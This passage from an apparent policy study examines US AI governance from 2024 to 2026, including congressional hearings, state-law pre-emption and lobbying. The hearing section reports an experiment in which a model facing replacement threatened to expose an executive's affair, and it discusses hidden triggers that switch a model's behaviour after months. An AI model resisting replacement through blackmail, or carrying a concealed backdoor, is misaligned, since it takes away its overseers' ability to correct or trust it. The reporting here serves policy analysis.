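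Drezner's finding about separate agencies does not fit the institute neatly either. As part of a larger agency, the institute should have been less likely to survive than a separate one, but more influential if it did. It survived with a changed purpose and had little influence.

### Would a law or its own budget have protected it?

If Congress had passed a law in 2024, it could have made safety testing a duty that Lutnick could not change by press release. The law would not have guaranteed that anyone listened. Kissinger bypassed the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency even though it was established by statute. To prevent what happened in 2026, Congress would have needed to write specific rules, such as a duty to publish results, a fixed term for the director, and a requirement to consult the centre before restricting a model.

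The AI Security and Innovation Act, which the House Science Committee considered in late June 2026, might have preserved the centre's new mission instead of its old one. It would have written the centre's existing work into law and allowed it up to $20 million. If that work included the duty to assess adversaries' AI, the centre would have had to continue those assessments even under a later president who wanted it to concentrate on shared dangers.

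A separate budget would probably have mattered less. Congress was already providing about $10 million a year, and that money did not tie the centre to its original purpose. More money would have paid for more tests and better-paid staff. A draft of a larger bill, the Great American AI Act, would authorise $100 million and move the centre out of NIST. The centre would also license independent auditors, and the largest developers would have to hire one. That would give companies a legal reason to deal with the centre, though they could still ignore their auditors' recommendations.

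Like the American institute, the British one has no regulatory powers, but Transformer found it more influential. It has more money, its chief technology officer also advises the prime minister, and it works closely with the national cyber security agency. The comparison suggests that support from the head of government, while it lasts, can do much of what a statute would.

Some members of the House Science Committee have discussed moving the centre from Commerce to the Department of Energy, War or State, because Commerce exists to promote economic growth, which can conflict with safety. If Model II is right, the choice of department would matter at least as much as the wording of the law. Staff at the War Department would probably test AI mainly for what an enemy could do with it, while the State Department at least has routines for negotiating with other countries about a shared danger.

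## AGI before the House committee on China, June 2025

On 25 June 2025, three weeks after Howard Lutnick gave the AI Safety Institute its new duties, the House Select Committee on China, which was created to counter the Chinese Communist Party, held a hearing on AGI. The transcript, *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025), is subtitled "Why U.S. AI Must Lead". John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman, opened by placing AI at the centre of a new Cold War. A few minutes later Raja Krishnamoorthi, the senior Democrat, played a film clip that he said showed "a rogue AI army that has broken loose from human control".

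At the June 2025 hearing, members of the House committee on China talked about losing control of AI, though they had good reason to talk about other things. Either the idea had begun to change how they saw the competition with China, or they had found a way to fit it into their existing view.

### What the three witnesses argued

Thomas Mahnken, who runs the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, a defence think tank, gave the most familiar account. He thought America could lose by slowing down out of fear or by carelessly letting China take its technology. He supported export controls but did not expect them to be enough, because Chinese firms would improve with time. He said controls on nuclear technology had worked fairly well because the technology was well defined and few people understood it.

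Mahnken suspected that nobody in China was having a similar conversation about the risks of AI. He offered no evidence, and the next year two Chinese scientists joined Bernie Sanders on Capitol Hill to call for cooperation. But Mahnken also described a danger to both countries. Chinese officers treat war as a science, he said, and might trust an AI system's plan enough to start a war they could not win.

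Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that America had to win the race and also get safety right. He expected someone to be able to build "powerful AI", which he compared to a country of geniuses in a data centre, by late 2026 or early 2027. People could misuse such systems, which could also do things their makers never intended.

Clark illustrated the second danger with an experiment. Anthropic's researchers invented a company and told their model Claude Opus 4 that it was an assistant there. They gave it emails implying that the company would soon replace it and that the executive responsible was having an affair. In some runs the model threatened to reveal the affair. Clark said that models from every major AI company behaved similarly in tests, though nobody had seen this in ordinary use.

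Clark then concluded, "We can manage this at home, but we can't manage this in China." The experiment does not support that contrast, since American models had produced the behaviour. His better argument was that American companies look for such behaviour and publish what they find. He asked Congress for stronger chip controls, more federal capacity to test models, and faster adoption of AI by government agencies.

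Mark Beall had helped launch the Pentagon's Joint AI Center and now worked for the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group. He told the committee that the United States was in two races with China. The first was the old contest for economic, military and political advantage, now with new tools. The second was the race to artificial superintelligence. He described it as "humanity against time" because people might lose control of what they built.

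Beall advised the committee to protect, promote and prepare. Protecting meant stopping China from buying, stealing or smuggling American technology, and promoting meant selling American AI abroad and removing barriers to its use by the armed forces. Preparing meant running a classified programme to measure how likely AI systems were to escape control or be used as weapons. If uncontrollable systems seemed close, he thought Washington should consider narrow talks with Beijing about limits on superintelligence that both sides could verify.

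### What the members asked

Fourteen members asked questions, seven from each party. Many covered several subjects in their five minutes.

| Subject | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| AI that escapes or resists control | Krishnamoorthi, Tokuda | Dunn, Moran |
| Chip controls, smuggling and theft | Krishnamoorthi, Torres | Moolenaar, Hinson |
| Rules for AI companies | Moulton, Khanna | LaHood, Johnson |
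| Electricity and data centres | Torres, Tokuda | Johnson, Moran |
| War and propaganda | Carson, Moulton | Nunn |
| Jobs | Brown, Khanna, Tokuda | None |

Members of both parties were concerned about losing control of AI, but a member or a witness tended to bring the conversation back to China.

Neal Dunn, a Florida Republican, had read about the blackmail experiment and asked whether he should worry that his computer might turn on him. Clark told him not to, since American companies publish such findings. He said the severe risks could come from Chinese models, because outsiders would not know about such behavior. Dunn then asked whether a Chinese model could behave well for six months and then change. Clark said developers could build in such a trigger, and one of his teams would need about a month to check a single model for it. Dunn replied that he was not sure he felt a lot better.

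Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, said that AI systems would soon do their own research, perhaps in ways people could not control. He asked what red line the Chinese must not cross. Beall put it at the point where an AGI could build its own successors, which would be dangerous in any country. Moran agreed that this was critical, and added that America had to win the race.

Right after the film clip, Krishnamoorthi said that China was making an all-out push to dominate AGI, but he also said that nobody should release AGI, American or Chinese, before knowing that it was safe. He was working on an AGI Safety Act that would require AGI to follow human values and the laws that apply to people.

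The two exchanges that came closest to discussing shared restraint both ran out of time. Seth Moulton, a Massachusetts Democrat, wanted an international agreement like the Geneva Conventions, mainly because he did not trust China to limit itself. Mahnken thought such an agreement was a long way off. Beall said Washington needed to know what it wanted on nuclear stability, autonomous weapons and superintelligence, but Moulton's time ended as Beall reached superintelligence. Jill Tokuda, a Hawaii Democrat, asked whether any country, "including our own", could lose control of an AGI that everyone would then have to deal with. She had spent most of her time on budget cuts and infrastructure, so she asked for written answers.

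Dusty Johnson, a South Dakota Republican, asked whether safety would slow America down. Clark compared safety features to airbags, which helped carmakers sell more cars, while Mahnken said that too much attention to safety would certainly reduce speed. Fox Business' *Lawmakers grapple with questions of safety vs speed in AI race* focused on this argument. The article quoted Krishnamoorthi on China's push for AGI but left out his remarks about a rogue AI army and Beall's about a second race, so its readers would not have learned that some members feared losing control of AI whoever won.

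The bills that members promoted that morning were mostly about China. Moolenaar spoke in favor of the Chip Security Act, which Congress was still considering in December 2026. He and Krishnamoorthi introduced the No Adversarial AI Act to stop federal agencies from using Chinese and Russian models. Only Krishnamoorthi's planned safety bill would have put a duty on American developers of AGI.

When Ashley Hinson, an Iowa Republican, asked about espionage, Beall recommended a bill to stop Chinese companies from renting restricted chips through the cloud. Commerce restricted such rentals seventeen months later, but it acted during the Megaspeed scandal, so the hearing probably had little influence on that decision.

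### Did the second race widen the committee's view?

Beall seems to have widened the committee's view only in part, because members took up his vocabulary for the second race more than his remedies. Tokuda cited his testimony when she asked about superintelligence, and Moran's question led to a serious answer about systems that build their successors. But nobody asked Beall about his classified testing programme or the conditions for a dialogue with Beijing.

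Ritchie Torres, a New York Democrat, said that the first country to reach superintelligence would probably become the superpower of the century, and he wanted the government to pursue dominance with the urgency of the Manhattan Project. Beall's distinction had left out this third race, in which countries compete to build the superintelligence that he feared any of them might fail to control.

America wins Torres's race if it builds superintelligence before China does, but humanity wins Beall's race only if someone works out how to control superintelligence before either country builds it.

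Faster American development makes *A* earlier, which helps in Torres's race but hurts in Beall's unless safety research also speeds up. Slowing China makes *C* later. If America is ahead, this does not change *A*, so it helps in Beall's race only if Americans use the extra time to wait or to work on control. Amodei's 2023 argument for "breathing room" depended on American companies accepting strict standards in return.

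Beall did not keep the two races separate either. When Darin LaHood, an Illinois Republican, asked about regulation, Beall answered that relative speed matters more than absolute speed, so America could keep its lead by accelerating while slowing China. That is good advice for Torres's race, but absolute speed is what matters in a race of humanity against time. Beall had also promised the committee a framework for American dominance, and he presented both races as races "with China".

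He may have had no choice. A witness who called the race a mistake would probably have persuaded few members, and his framing put the danger of losing control on the record of a committee that could have ignored it. But it also let members accept his warning without giving up anything they already wanted.

### Where an issue is heard

In *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993), the political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones argue that each policy venue favours some "policy images" over others, because its members have particular duties and deal with particular groups. A policy image is the way people understand and talk about an issue, and it mixes facts with feelings.

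Baumgartner and Jones's best-known case is American nuclear power. In the 1950s most people associated it with progress and cheap energy. The Atomic Energy Commission and a friendly joint committee of Congress ran the policy and had good reason to protect that image. Critics who worried about accidents got little from either body, so they went to courts, state regulators and other congressional committees. The bad news that emerged there damaged the image, which drew in still more venues. In 1977 Congress abolished the joint committee. Baumgartner and Jones traced the shift by coding the tone of magazine articles and counting which committees held hearings.

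Allison's action channels determine who bargains over a decision. The theory adds that the venue also affects what the participants think they are deciding. It suggests that people who are losing can try to move the issue to another venue.

The China committee may have made AGI look like a contest, but members may have already seen it as one and brought it to the committee for that reason. Comparing the hearing with others helps distinguish between these explanations, especially when similar people testified elsewhere.

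On 19 September 2023 a Senate homeland security subcommittee discussed the catastrophic risks of AI (Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, *Advanced Technology*, 2023). The subcommittee's chair, Maggie Hassan, a New Hampshire Democrat, thought Congress had paid too little attention to dangers such as AI helping terrorists develop unconventional weapons. She wanted the law eventually to require that all AI hardware run only fundamentally safe systems. Mitt Romney, the senior Republican, said he was "more terrified about AI" than hopeful. He mentioned risks to humanity and wondered whether an international agreement was realistic.

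The witnesses were already familiar with the competition with China. Jeff Alstott of the RAND Corporation had worked on technology at the National Security Council. Dewey Murdick ran CSET, the think tank whose former staff had helped design the chip controls. Gregory Allen, like Beall, had worked at the Pentagon's Joint AI Center.

Allen talked mostly about small groups with cheap technology. The Islamic State had flown more than 300 drone missions in one month during the 2016 battle of Mosul, using drones that typically cost $650. A Japanese cult had tried to make biological weapons in the 1990s with only a handful of trained scientists. Alstott warned that AI could help a lone person cause a pandemic. He wanted anyone running a cluster of more than 10,000 advanced chips to report it to the government, protect it from hackers and check who was using it.

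Alstott's proposal and Moolenaar's Chip Security Act would both help the government locate powerful chips. Alstott's would have applied to American companies at home, while Moolenaar's was meant to catch chips on their way to China. People from similar circles proposed similar measures against different dangers, and each danger matched the work of the committee that heard about it. This fits the theory of venues and counts somewhat against the idea that people's former contacts determine how they see a new issue.

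The comparison is imperfect because the hearings were almost two years apart, and in that time DeepSeek had its success and a new president took office. Rivalry was also part of Hassan's hearing, where she spoke of staying ahead of adversaries.

Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, studied the six hearings on AI oversight that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. The hearings had 21 witnesses and about 15 hours of testimony, on subjects from general rules to journalism and election deepfakes. Leach used thematic analysis, reading for recurring ideas instead of counting words, and sorted the witnesses by whom they represented, which was mostly the technology industry. Participants told stories about what AI had done and would do, and used these to support some kinds of regulation and dismiss others as anything from infeasible to anti-American.

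The last finding is a problem for a simple version of the theory. If speakers in a subcommittee on privacy and technology were already calling some kinds of regulation anti-American, the argument did not originate in the China committee. Leach attributes it to industry influence, which would reach every venue where companies testify. But she considers much of the talk about AGI to be hype, which may make her quicker to see commercial motives than sincere alarm.

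Anthropic's Amodei supported strict standards for American companies when he testified to the Senate subcommittee in July 2023. At the China committee's hearing in June 2025, Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, asked Anthropic's Clark whether outside checks should be compulsory for some high-risk uses of AI. Clark thought it was too early because people first had to agree on the tests, ideally within a year. The change could reflect the different venue, an administration less inclined to regulate, or the company's commercial interests.

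### What researchers found by counting words

Studies of policy texts can draw on a wider range of sources than a few hearings. In *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025) examined 25 American "speech acts", meaning official documents or public statements by people with the standing to influence debate. These came from government bodies, scientific and technical organisations, and two news outlets, CNN and the *New York Times*. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells marked passages with 30 codes, such as "risk" and "adversary", then counted how often pairs of codes occurred together.

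The paper found two ways of treating AI as a security matter. Language about threats names an enemy and calls for urgent, exceptional action, while language about risks describes harm that could come from many directions and leads to precautions and regulation. Government texts seemed to use one or the other depending on the department or agency behind them. Biden's 2023 executive order on AI was mostly about risk. Scientific organisations more often described a danger to all of humanity. Two of the texts did not treat AI as a security matter.

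The counts for "catastrophic" and "adversary" show the split most clearly.

| Also coded as | "Catastrophic" | "Adversary" |
|---|---|---|
| Security | 29 | 25 |
| Control | 41 | 13 |
| Regulation | 19 | 1 |
| Militarization | 0 | 18 |

Texts that discussed catastrophe also tended to discuss control and regulation, while those that discussed an adversary tended to discuss military uses. This roughly matches the difference between the shared-risk framing and the China-competition coalition's view. But the researchers chose only 25 texts, by hand, so a few long documents could account for much of the pattern. The word "control" might also mean either control over an AI system or export controls.

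Guo and Zhang (2026), in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, compared official policy texts from the European Union, the United States and China, published between 2023 and 2025. They included laws such as the EU's AI Act, executive orders such as Biden's, and national strategies. Software looked for words that appeared within 15 words of each other more often than chance would predict, using a measure called normalised pointwise mutual information:

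NPMI(x, y) = ln[p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y))] / −ln p(x, y)

Here p(x) is the share of 15-word windows that contain word x, and p(x, y) is the share that contain both x and y. If each word appears in 10 percent of windows and they appear together in 5 percent, the score is about 0.54. The score is zero for two unrelated words and one for words that only appear together.

The word most closely associated with "safety" was "health" in the European texts (0.517), "robustness" in the American ones (0.383) and "stability" in the Chinese ones (0.242), though the Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security. Guo and Zhang then linked the associated words into networks. The best-connected term was "high risk" in the EU and "risk" in the United States. They conclude that the three governments use the same words for different things. Europe treats AI as a product to certify, America as a system to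 improve, and China as part of society's infrastructure.

The five best-connected words in the American network do not include China or any adversary. One might have expected them to if the China-competition coalition had absorbed AI policy as a whole. But Biden's order dealt at length with matters such as privacy and employment, and it was no longer in force when the select committee met.

The rankings are also fragile. The published scores are consistent with networks of 50 words each. In the American network, "risk" would then be linked to 19 of the other 49 words and "right" to 18, so one link more or less could have changed the order. The researchers also set the method to keep certain words, including "AI" and "safety", that it might otherwise have dropped.

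Word patterns alone can show that an office or a country talks about AI in a distinctive way, and when that changes, but not why. An agency may write about adversaries because its mandate requires it, because its staff believe in the danger, or because doing so helps it win funding, and the word patterns would look the same in each case. A better test of a venue's effect would follow the same people or the same task from one institution to another. The AI Safety Institute comes close, because it kept testing models while Lutnick's instructions introduced the new emphasis on adversaries.

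### The committee in April 2026

On 16 April 2026 the committee held another hearing on AI, called "China's Campaign to Steal America's AI Edge". Khanna had replaced Krishnamoorthi as the senior Democrat. Although Carson had been present for the discussion of rogue AI at the 2025 hearing, he recalled that hearing in *Representative André Carson's Opening Statement* as one that had made the stakes of the competition with China very clear.

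Theft was now the main subject. *Chairman Moolenaar's Opening Statement* (Moolenaar, 2026) described a case the Justice Department had announced in March over the alleged smuggling of $2.5 billion worth of chips. A report the committee released that day also accused China of extracting capabilities from American models through "industrial-scale fraud", according to *China Gets Restricted AI Chips Via Smuggling, House Panel Says* (Pearson, 2026). This refers to distillation, which means training a weaker model on the answers of a stronger one. Khanna asked the witnesses whether distillation was the biggest threat (House Select Committee on China Democrats, *Ranking Member Khanna and Select Committee Democrats Question Witnesses*).

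Dmitri Alperovitch, chair of the think tank Silverado Policy Accelerator, compared selling China advanced chips to selling the Soviets rockets during the race to the moon, according to Bloomberg Law's *Congress Urged to Pass Stricter AI Export Controls Against China* (2026). Democrats also used the rivalry to defend older priorities. Lokmat Times quotes Carson warning that America could "shoot ourselves in the foot" with immigration restrictions and funding cuts. Krishnamoorthi had used the same phrase for the same purpose ten months earlier.

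Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, disputed a central claim of the 2025 hearing when he testified that China's policymakers were not aiming for AGI, citing the AI+ Initiative among his evidence. The Chinese companies that did talk about AGI had far less money and computing power than their American rivals. Alibaba planned to invest about $53 billion over three years, while four American companies planned to spend $650 billion in 2026 alone. Chan wrote that America would have the decisive advantage if the contest were only about computing power and AGI.

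Krishnamoorthi had told the committee that China was making an all-out push for AGI. If Chan is right, only American companies were pushing hard in the race Torres described, and the case for accelerating to beat China was weaker than members had believed. Chan still took the competition seriously. He thought China might do better in cheap models, robots and worldwide adoption, and he wanted Washington to put most of its effort into strengthening American AI.

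The committee's main policies did not depend on who was right about AGI. Chips and stolen models are useful to a country whether it wants better factories or superintelligence, so members could accept Chan's account and still support every control they had favoured in 2025.

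## The fight over state AI laws, 2025–2026

On 1 July 2025, six days after the House committee on China held its hearing on AGI, the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a plan to bar states from regulating AI for ten years. The plan failed even though its supporters had warned, as *Mutually Assured Deregulation* recounts, that America would lose the AI arms race to China without it. Politicians of both parties routinely used such arguments.

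The chip controls had mainly hurt Chinese buyers and a few American exporters, but the ten-year moratorium on state AI laws would have overridden laws that protected people in the senators' own states. Lawyers call this kind of federal override pre-emption. In Baumgartner and Jones's terms, each state legislature is a venue where people who lose in Washington can try again, and the moratorium would have closed all fifty legislatures to them on AI.

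### From a moratorium to a federal floor

State legislators introduced 1,134 AI bills in 2025 and enacted 131, by a trade group's count in Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Colorado had passed a law against discrimination by algorithms, and New York legislators had passed the RAISE Act, which put safety duties on developers of the largest models. Technology companies complained of a "patchwork" of rules. R Street Institute's *AI Policy in Congress Mid-2025* (2025), which argues for pre-emption, warned that the patchwork could make it harder for American firms to compete with China.

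On 8 May 2025 the Senate Commerce Committee, chaired by Ted Cruz, held a hearing called "Winning the AI Race". Altman, who in 2023 had suggested licensing powerful models, now said it would be "disastrous" to require government approval in advance. Two weeks later the House passed the moratorium as part of a large tax and spending bill. Representatives had to accept or reject the whole bill, so their votes are poor evidence of what they thought about AI.

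In the Senate, Cruz negotiated a five-year version of the moratorium with Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican. She then abandoned it because she thought it could let technology companies go on exploiting children, artists and conservatives, and 99 senators, including Cruz, voted to strike the moratorium from the bill. Probably fewer had opposed it from the start, since senators had little reason to defend a measure that was about to lose.

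By November, Republican lawmakers were circulating new language to stop states from enforcing their AI laws, as Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*. Without waiting for them, Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December, which aimed at a "minimally burdensome" national policy, according to Harvard University's *New Article from Our Research Team on U.S. AI Policy and Law* (2026). The order required the attorney general to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws. It also made states with "onerous" laws ineligible for part of a federal broadband fund.

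A president cannot repeal a state law by executive order. Alan Butler, who runs the privacy group EPIC, made this point within days (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026). But the administration could sue states, withhold money from them and pressure their legislators.

In Utah, Republican state representative Doug Fiefia proposed a bill requiring the largest AI developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. It cleared a committee without dissent. In February 2026, a White House office wrote to the Republican leader of the state senate that it was "categorically opposed" to the "unfixable" bill, which then died in the senate. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) adds that Fiefia unseated a state senator in a June primary with 69.5 percent of the vote.

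In May, Colorado replaced its AI law with one based on giving people notice. EPIC complained that the new version dropped many of the safety and testing requirements. The Justice Department and Elon Musk's xAI had sued over the original law, but no court had ruled. In July, the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a statement that laws like Colorado's original were invalid where they conflicted with federal regulation.

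Only Congress could settle the matter permanently. On 20 March 2026 the White House sent it a framework for a single national standard. In early June, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published the 269-page draft of the Great American AI Act. It called for a three-year freeze on state laws about AI development and twice-yearly outside audits of the leading companies. It would also have written existing federal AI programmes into law, according to Kelley (2026), in *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that unions and consumer groups objected and that House Democrats rejected the draft within hours.

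In July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. It would cover only developers who train a model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, a threshold meant for the largest systems. States could not add duties for these developers on risk disclosure, outside audits or incident reporting, but they could still enforce general laws and protect children.

In November the Democrats won both chambers of Congress, and Trahan began to rewrite the bill. Her new version would make federal law a minimum standard, overriding only state laws that were weaker, which is nearly the reverse of the moratorium. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Obernolte had not agreed to the changes and Trahan might go ahead without him.

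By early December, Congress had passed neither version. Leicht, in *The Next Three Phases of AI Politics*, expected the best chance for an AI law to come right after the midterms, before the next primaries. One obstacle is the kind of internal bargaining that Allison's Model III describes. Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become speaker in January 2027, has not ruled out a special House panel on AI, but some incoming committee chairs are lobbying against it to protect their jurisdictions.

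### What held the opponents together

The groups that resisted pre-emption wanted different things, and each might have accepted a deal that did little for the others.

| Opponents | What they feared losing | What might win them over |
|---|---|---|
| Child-safety groups and populist conservatives | State laws that protect children online | Age checks and other child protections in federal law |
| State lawmakers | The power to act on new harms when Congress does not | For Fiefia, keeping control of child safety, deepfakes and fraud |
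| Privacy and civil liberties groups | State rules on safety, testing and discrimination | A federal law that matches the strongest state protections |
| AI-safety groups | State rules for the most advanced models | Stronger federal rules for those models |

Groups that had reason to worry about the AI industry's influence judged the White House framework by different standards, which shows how easily they could split. EPIC called it "light on protection and heavy on promotion of dangerous AI systems". Janet Vestal Kelly, head of the new child-safety group Alliance for a Better Future, called it "an excellent start" because it included age verification.

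Supporters of pre-emption saw an opportunity to win over child-safety groups. Nathan Leamer of Build American AI, an industry-backed advocacy group, told The Daily Signal that adding protections for children was the only way to do so. Jon Schweppe of the American Principles Project, a conservative group, was ready to bargain, saying, "We just have to make deals." *Inside the Massive Advocacy Blitz to Set AI Regulations* (Mitchell, 2026) reports both remarks.

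The alliance as a whole shared an opponent and a demand to leave state laws alone, but it lacked the shared beliefs of an advocacy coalition. Its members disagreed about which dangers were serious, and some would have dropped the demand in exchange for large enough concessions.

State lawmakers come closer to forming a coalition. They agree on who should act, which is a policy core belief, and they work together across party lines. In June 2026, 203 of them from 42 states signed a letter against the three-year freeze, warning that technology companies would "almost certainly weaponize such a provision in court". Fiefia signed it, and he leads a national task force on state AI policy with Monique Priestley, a Vermont Democrat. The German Marshall Fund's *Making AI—and Making It Work for All* describes a split inside both parties, with many members of Congress favouring pre-emption and many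 state legislators opposing it.

This bipartisanship may not last. *How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2025) studies how partisan triggers can divide the parties over AI after an apparently bipartisan start. If Trahan passes a floor with only Democratic votes, Republican state lawmakers will have to choose between their party and a bill that protects their powers.

### How much AGI mattered

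Concern about AGI probably had little effect on the Senate vote. Blackburn's stated reasons were about children, artists and conservatives. The public was also worried mostly about things other than AGI. In a March 2026 Quinnipiac University poll cited by Roll Call, 80 percent of respondents were concerned about AI and 70 percent expected it to reduce jobs. The German Marshall Fund counted more than 100 localities where opposition to data centres had spread.

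In November, more than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice of candidate. The question combined the two, so voters angry about electricity bills and voters afraid of superintelligence would have given the same answer.

But some of the laws at stake covered the most powerful AI systems. *Mapping the AI Ecosystem*, a Georgetown University student paper by Dinesh, finds that OpenAI asked the government in 2025 to override state rules on the security of frontier models, the most advanced ones. The company named a California safety bill, SB 1047, which the governor had already vetoed. New York's RAISE Act survived and takes effect on 1 January 2027. People who wanted to protect children therefore also preserved a law that people worried about AGI wanted, whether or not they shared that worry.

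The alliance might not protect such laws next time. At a panel in Washington on 1 December 2026, Fiefia said that states should keep authority over child safety, deepfakes and fraud while the federal government deals with catastrophic risks that cross state lines (Keith 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). This division is sensible in principle, since no state can contain a dangerous AI system alone. But it would give Washington responsibility for the most serious risks, and politicians there are more likely to discuss them as part of a race with China. Fiefia still plans to reintroduce his Utah bill, which covers the largest models, so he does not seem willing to wait for Congress.

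Concern about advanced AI became more visible in the bills of 2026. A safety group complained that the June draft did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI", according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Trahan's autumn rewrite would require disclosure and audits from American companies when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. That is close to what Nathaniel Moran had asked about at the China committee's hearing.

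In the fight over the moratorium, legislators mostly treated AI as a consumer issue, as the Senate Judiciary subcommittee had in 2023. To the extent that an older issue absorbed AGI in this debate, it was consumer protection.

### A division over regulation

In work presented in August 2025, researchers applied the advocacy coalition framework to AI policy under Biden and also found a conflict over regulation. They coded the beliefs, resources and strategies of two coalitions. The libertarian "innovation regulationists" wanted as few rules as possible, while the "ethical regulationists" wanted stricter controls. The researchers concluded that the innovation regulationists had kept regulation limited, which helped to explain why the United States had so few binding rules despite growing risks.

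The fight over state AI laws challenges the idea that the China-competition coalition absorbed AI policy. If it had, the sides on AI should match the sides on China, but the two coalitions in this fight divide over how far the government should control companies at home.

One answer is that nearly everyone in Washington accepted the rivalry with China, so it could not divide them, though a shared belief could still limit what either side proposed. If so, the two coalitions competed over domestic rules within a consensus about China. But the same finding would appear if China mattered little to domestic AI policy. A study that set out to explain American reluctance to regulate was also always likely to find a division over regulation.

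People's positions offer a better test of whether domestic regulation and technological competition were separate subsystems. David Sacks wanted fewer rules for AI at home and more chip sales abroad, including to China. Moran, a member of the China committee, told the committee that America had to win the race. In November 2026 he became a co-chair of the new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus with two Democrats. Lau and colleagues report that its members want to curb AI's dangers without giving up American leadership. An observer could not have predicted either man's position on regulation from his view of China. Two people cannot settle the question, but their positions suggest that the subsystems were at least partly separate.

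### What 10,068 comments contained

A much larger body of evidence comes from public comments on the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. The White House requested them in February 2025 and published 10,068 responses that April. Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025) read 45 of them closely for their Harvard working paper, *The People Have Spoken*, and sorted the whole set with Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash language model.

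The paper excludes 485 comments as unserious, vague or off topic. Large technology companies submitted 16 of the remaining 9,583, smaller ones and investors submitted 249, and what the paper calls civil society submitted 9,318. The model gave most comments two of six labels: accelerationist, responsible AI advocate, open AI innovator, safety advocate, public interest AI supporter, and national security hawk.

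Pre-emption was one of the issues that most clearly divided companies from civil society groups. Google, Meta and venture capital firms wanted federal law to override state laws, but civil society groups tended to welcome experiments by the states. Companies talked about American leadership, infrastructure and speed, while civil society groups talked about bias, rights and redress.

Few companies were safety advocates, the label for those who put long-term or catastrophic risks first. Anthropic was the main one. It asked for compulsory tests if there was evidence of critical national security risks, but it also wanted stricter export controls, so the paper also counts it among the hawks. Amodei had proposed the same combination to the Senate in 2023. The paper's other example of a safety advocate, Intel, wrote mostly about secure hardware, which has little to do with losing control of AGI.

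The category "civil society" includes private individuals, universities, banks and trade associations, and some of those associations, such as the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, supported pre-emption. The commenters chose to write in, so they are not a representative sample of Americans. Many were angry about the use of copyrighted work to train AI, a dominant theme among 463 strongly critical comments that received only one label.

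The instructions to the language model may also have inflated the number of hawks. Carvão and colleagues told it to apply that label to any comment that stressed American leadership in international competition, and not to label such a comment "responsible AI" merely because the writer also discussed managing risks. When they compared Gemini with another model, GPT-4 Turbo, their labels matched for about 99 percent of institutions but only about 85 percent of outlooks, and matching labels can still be wrong.

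Even so, the close reading of company comments, which does not depend on the automated labels, shows an industry largely united on pre-emption. The same companies disagreed about chip exports. The Conference Board's *Future of AI Policy* found that some wanted tighter controls and others wanted to rethink them. If company influence explains American AI policy, the companies should have done best on pre-emption, where they largely agreed.

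### What the industry spent

American companies must report their federal lobbying. Dinesh used figures up to the summer of 2025 from OpenSecrets, a research group that tracks money in politics.

| Company | Lobbying since 2020, in millions of dollars | Bills lobbied on in 2024 | Of which AI-related |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 90.9 | 43 | 11 |
| Amazon | 84.5 | 108 | 7 |
| Google | 58.2 | 103 | 22 |
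| Microsoft | 44.2 | 126 | 30 |
| Palantir | 17.3 | 7 | 0 |
| OpenAI | 2.6 | 9 | 9 |
| Nvidia | 2.2 | 1 | 1 |
| Anthropic | 1.4 | 4 | 4 |

The eight companies spent about $301 million on lobbying, most of which concerned subjects other than AI. Dinesh counted a bill as AI-related only if its title mentioned AI, algorithms or deepfakes. That method would have missed the moratorium, which was in a budget bill. The bill counts are also for the year before Congress considered the moratorium. Total spending is a poor guide to influence too. Nvidia spent about a fortieth of what Meta did, yet its chief executive's access to Trump helped change the rules on chip exports.

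New political groups also brought money to the fight. Build American AI is the advocacy arm of Leading the Future, the $100 million fund launched by OpenAI's Greg Brockman and Andreessen Horowitz. In April 2026 Innovation Council Action, which Sacks backs, said it would spend another $100 million against AI regulation. Alliance for a Better Future planned to spend at least $10 million on the other side. The groups announced these sums themselves, and campaign finance filings would be better evidence of what they spent. Innovation Council Action's money came too late to affect the 2025 Senate vote.

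Another way to look for influence is to compare what companies asked for with what they got, as Dinesh did for the AI Action Plan of July 2025. Meta had asked for a nationwide permit for data centres under the Clean Water Act, and the plan proposed to explore one. A match that specific is fairly good evidence that officials used Meta's comment. The plan also proposed to steer federal money away from states with burdensome AI rules, which resembles what Amazon, Google and OpenAI wanted.

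The second match is weaker evidence because the companies were asking for something the administration already favoured. In January 2025 Trump had ordered the removal of barriers to American leadership in AI, and in February, before the comment period ended, Vice President JD Vance attacked "excessive regulation" in a speech. Dinesh argues that officials were legally required to consider the comments, but the law he cites governs binding regulations, and the plan was a statement of policy. He also found that the plan called for stronger enforcement of chip controls, although Google and OpenAI had asked for looser ones.

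To establish that an industry has captured a policy, one must show that the result puts private interests above the public's and identify a channel through which companies brought it about. On pre-emption, the companies' success depended heavily on who was deciding. They got an executive order, a White House framework and a letter against the Utah bill. But they lost the Senate vote and failed to stop a broad AI law in Connecticut, which the governor signed although CCIA, a trade group, had asked for a veto.

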